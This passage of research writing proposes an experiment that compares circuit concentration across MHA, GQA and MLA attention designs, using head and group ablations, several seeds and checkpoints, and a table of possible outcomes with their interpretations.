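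Determining how the architecture affects circuits requires training models with different architectures. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) offers a partial template. It compares 1.2-billion-parameter models with different numbers of query and KV heads and finds that adding query heads lowers the loss more than adding the same number of KV heads, but it doesn't examine circuits.

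A decisive experiment would train MHA, GQA and MLA models on the same text in the same order, with the same number of layers and query heads. GQA and MLA have fewer weights in the key and value maps, so their MLP blocks would have to be wider to keep the total number of weights equal. Each design would need perhaps six seeds, as in Xu's story model. Each would also need several checkpoints, because *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) finds that the size of a circuit can fluctuate considerably during training.

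For every model, the researchers would remove query heads one by one, in order of their measured effect, and plot the damage to each task against the number removed. They would then repeat this with whole groups. In the MHA models, sets of heads from one layer would stand in for groups, chosen as carefully as the KV heads in the GQA models. The possible outcomes for GQA have different meanings:

| Outcome | Interpretation |
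|---|---|
| Damage rises faster per query head in GQA than in MHA, for most seeds | Sharing concentrates circuits |
| Damage rises equally fast per query head, but faster per KV head than per single MHA head | The difference comes from counting |
| The most damaging groups also ruin ordinary text | The ablation has found a general bottleneck |
| Seeds of one design differ as much as the designs do | Any effect of sharing is too small to matter for a single model |

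Researchers could use the same models to test whether induction heads gather in one layer more often in MLA than in MHA. They would identify these heads on repeated random tokens and confirm them by ablation. The claim could hold even if that layer changed with the seed.
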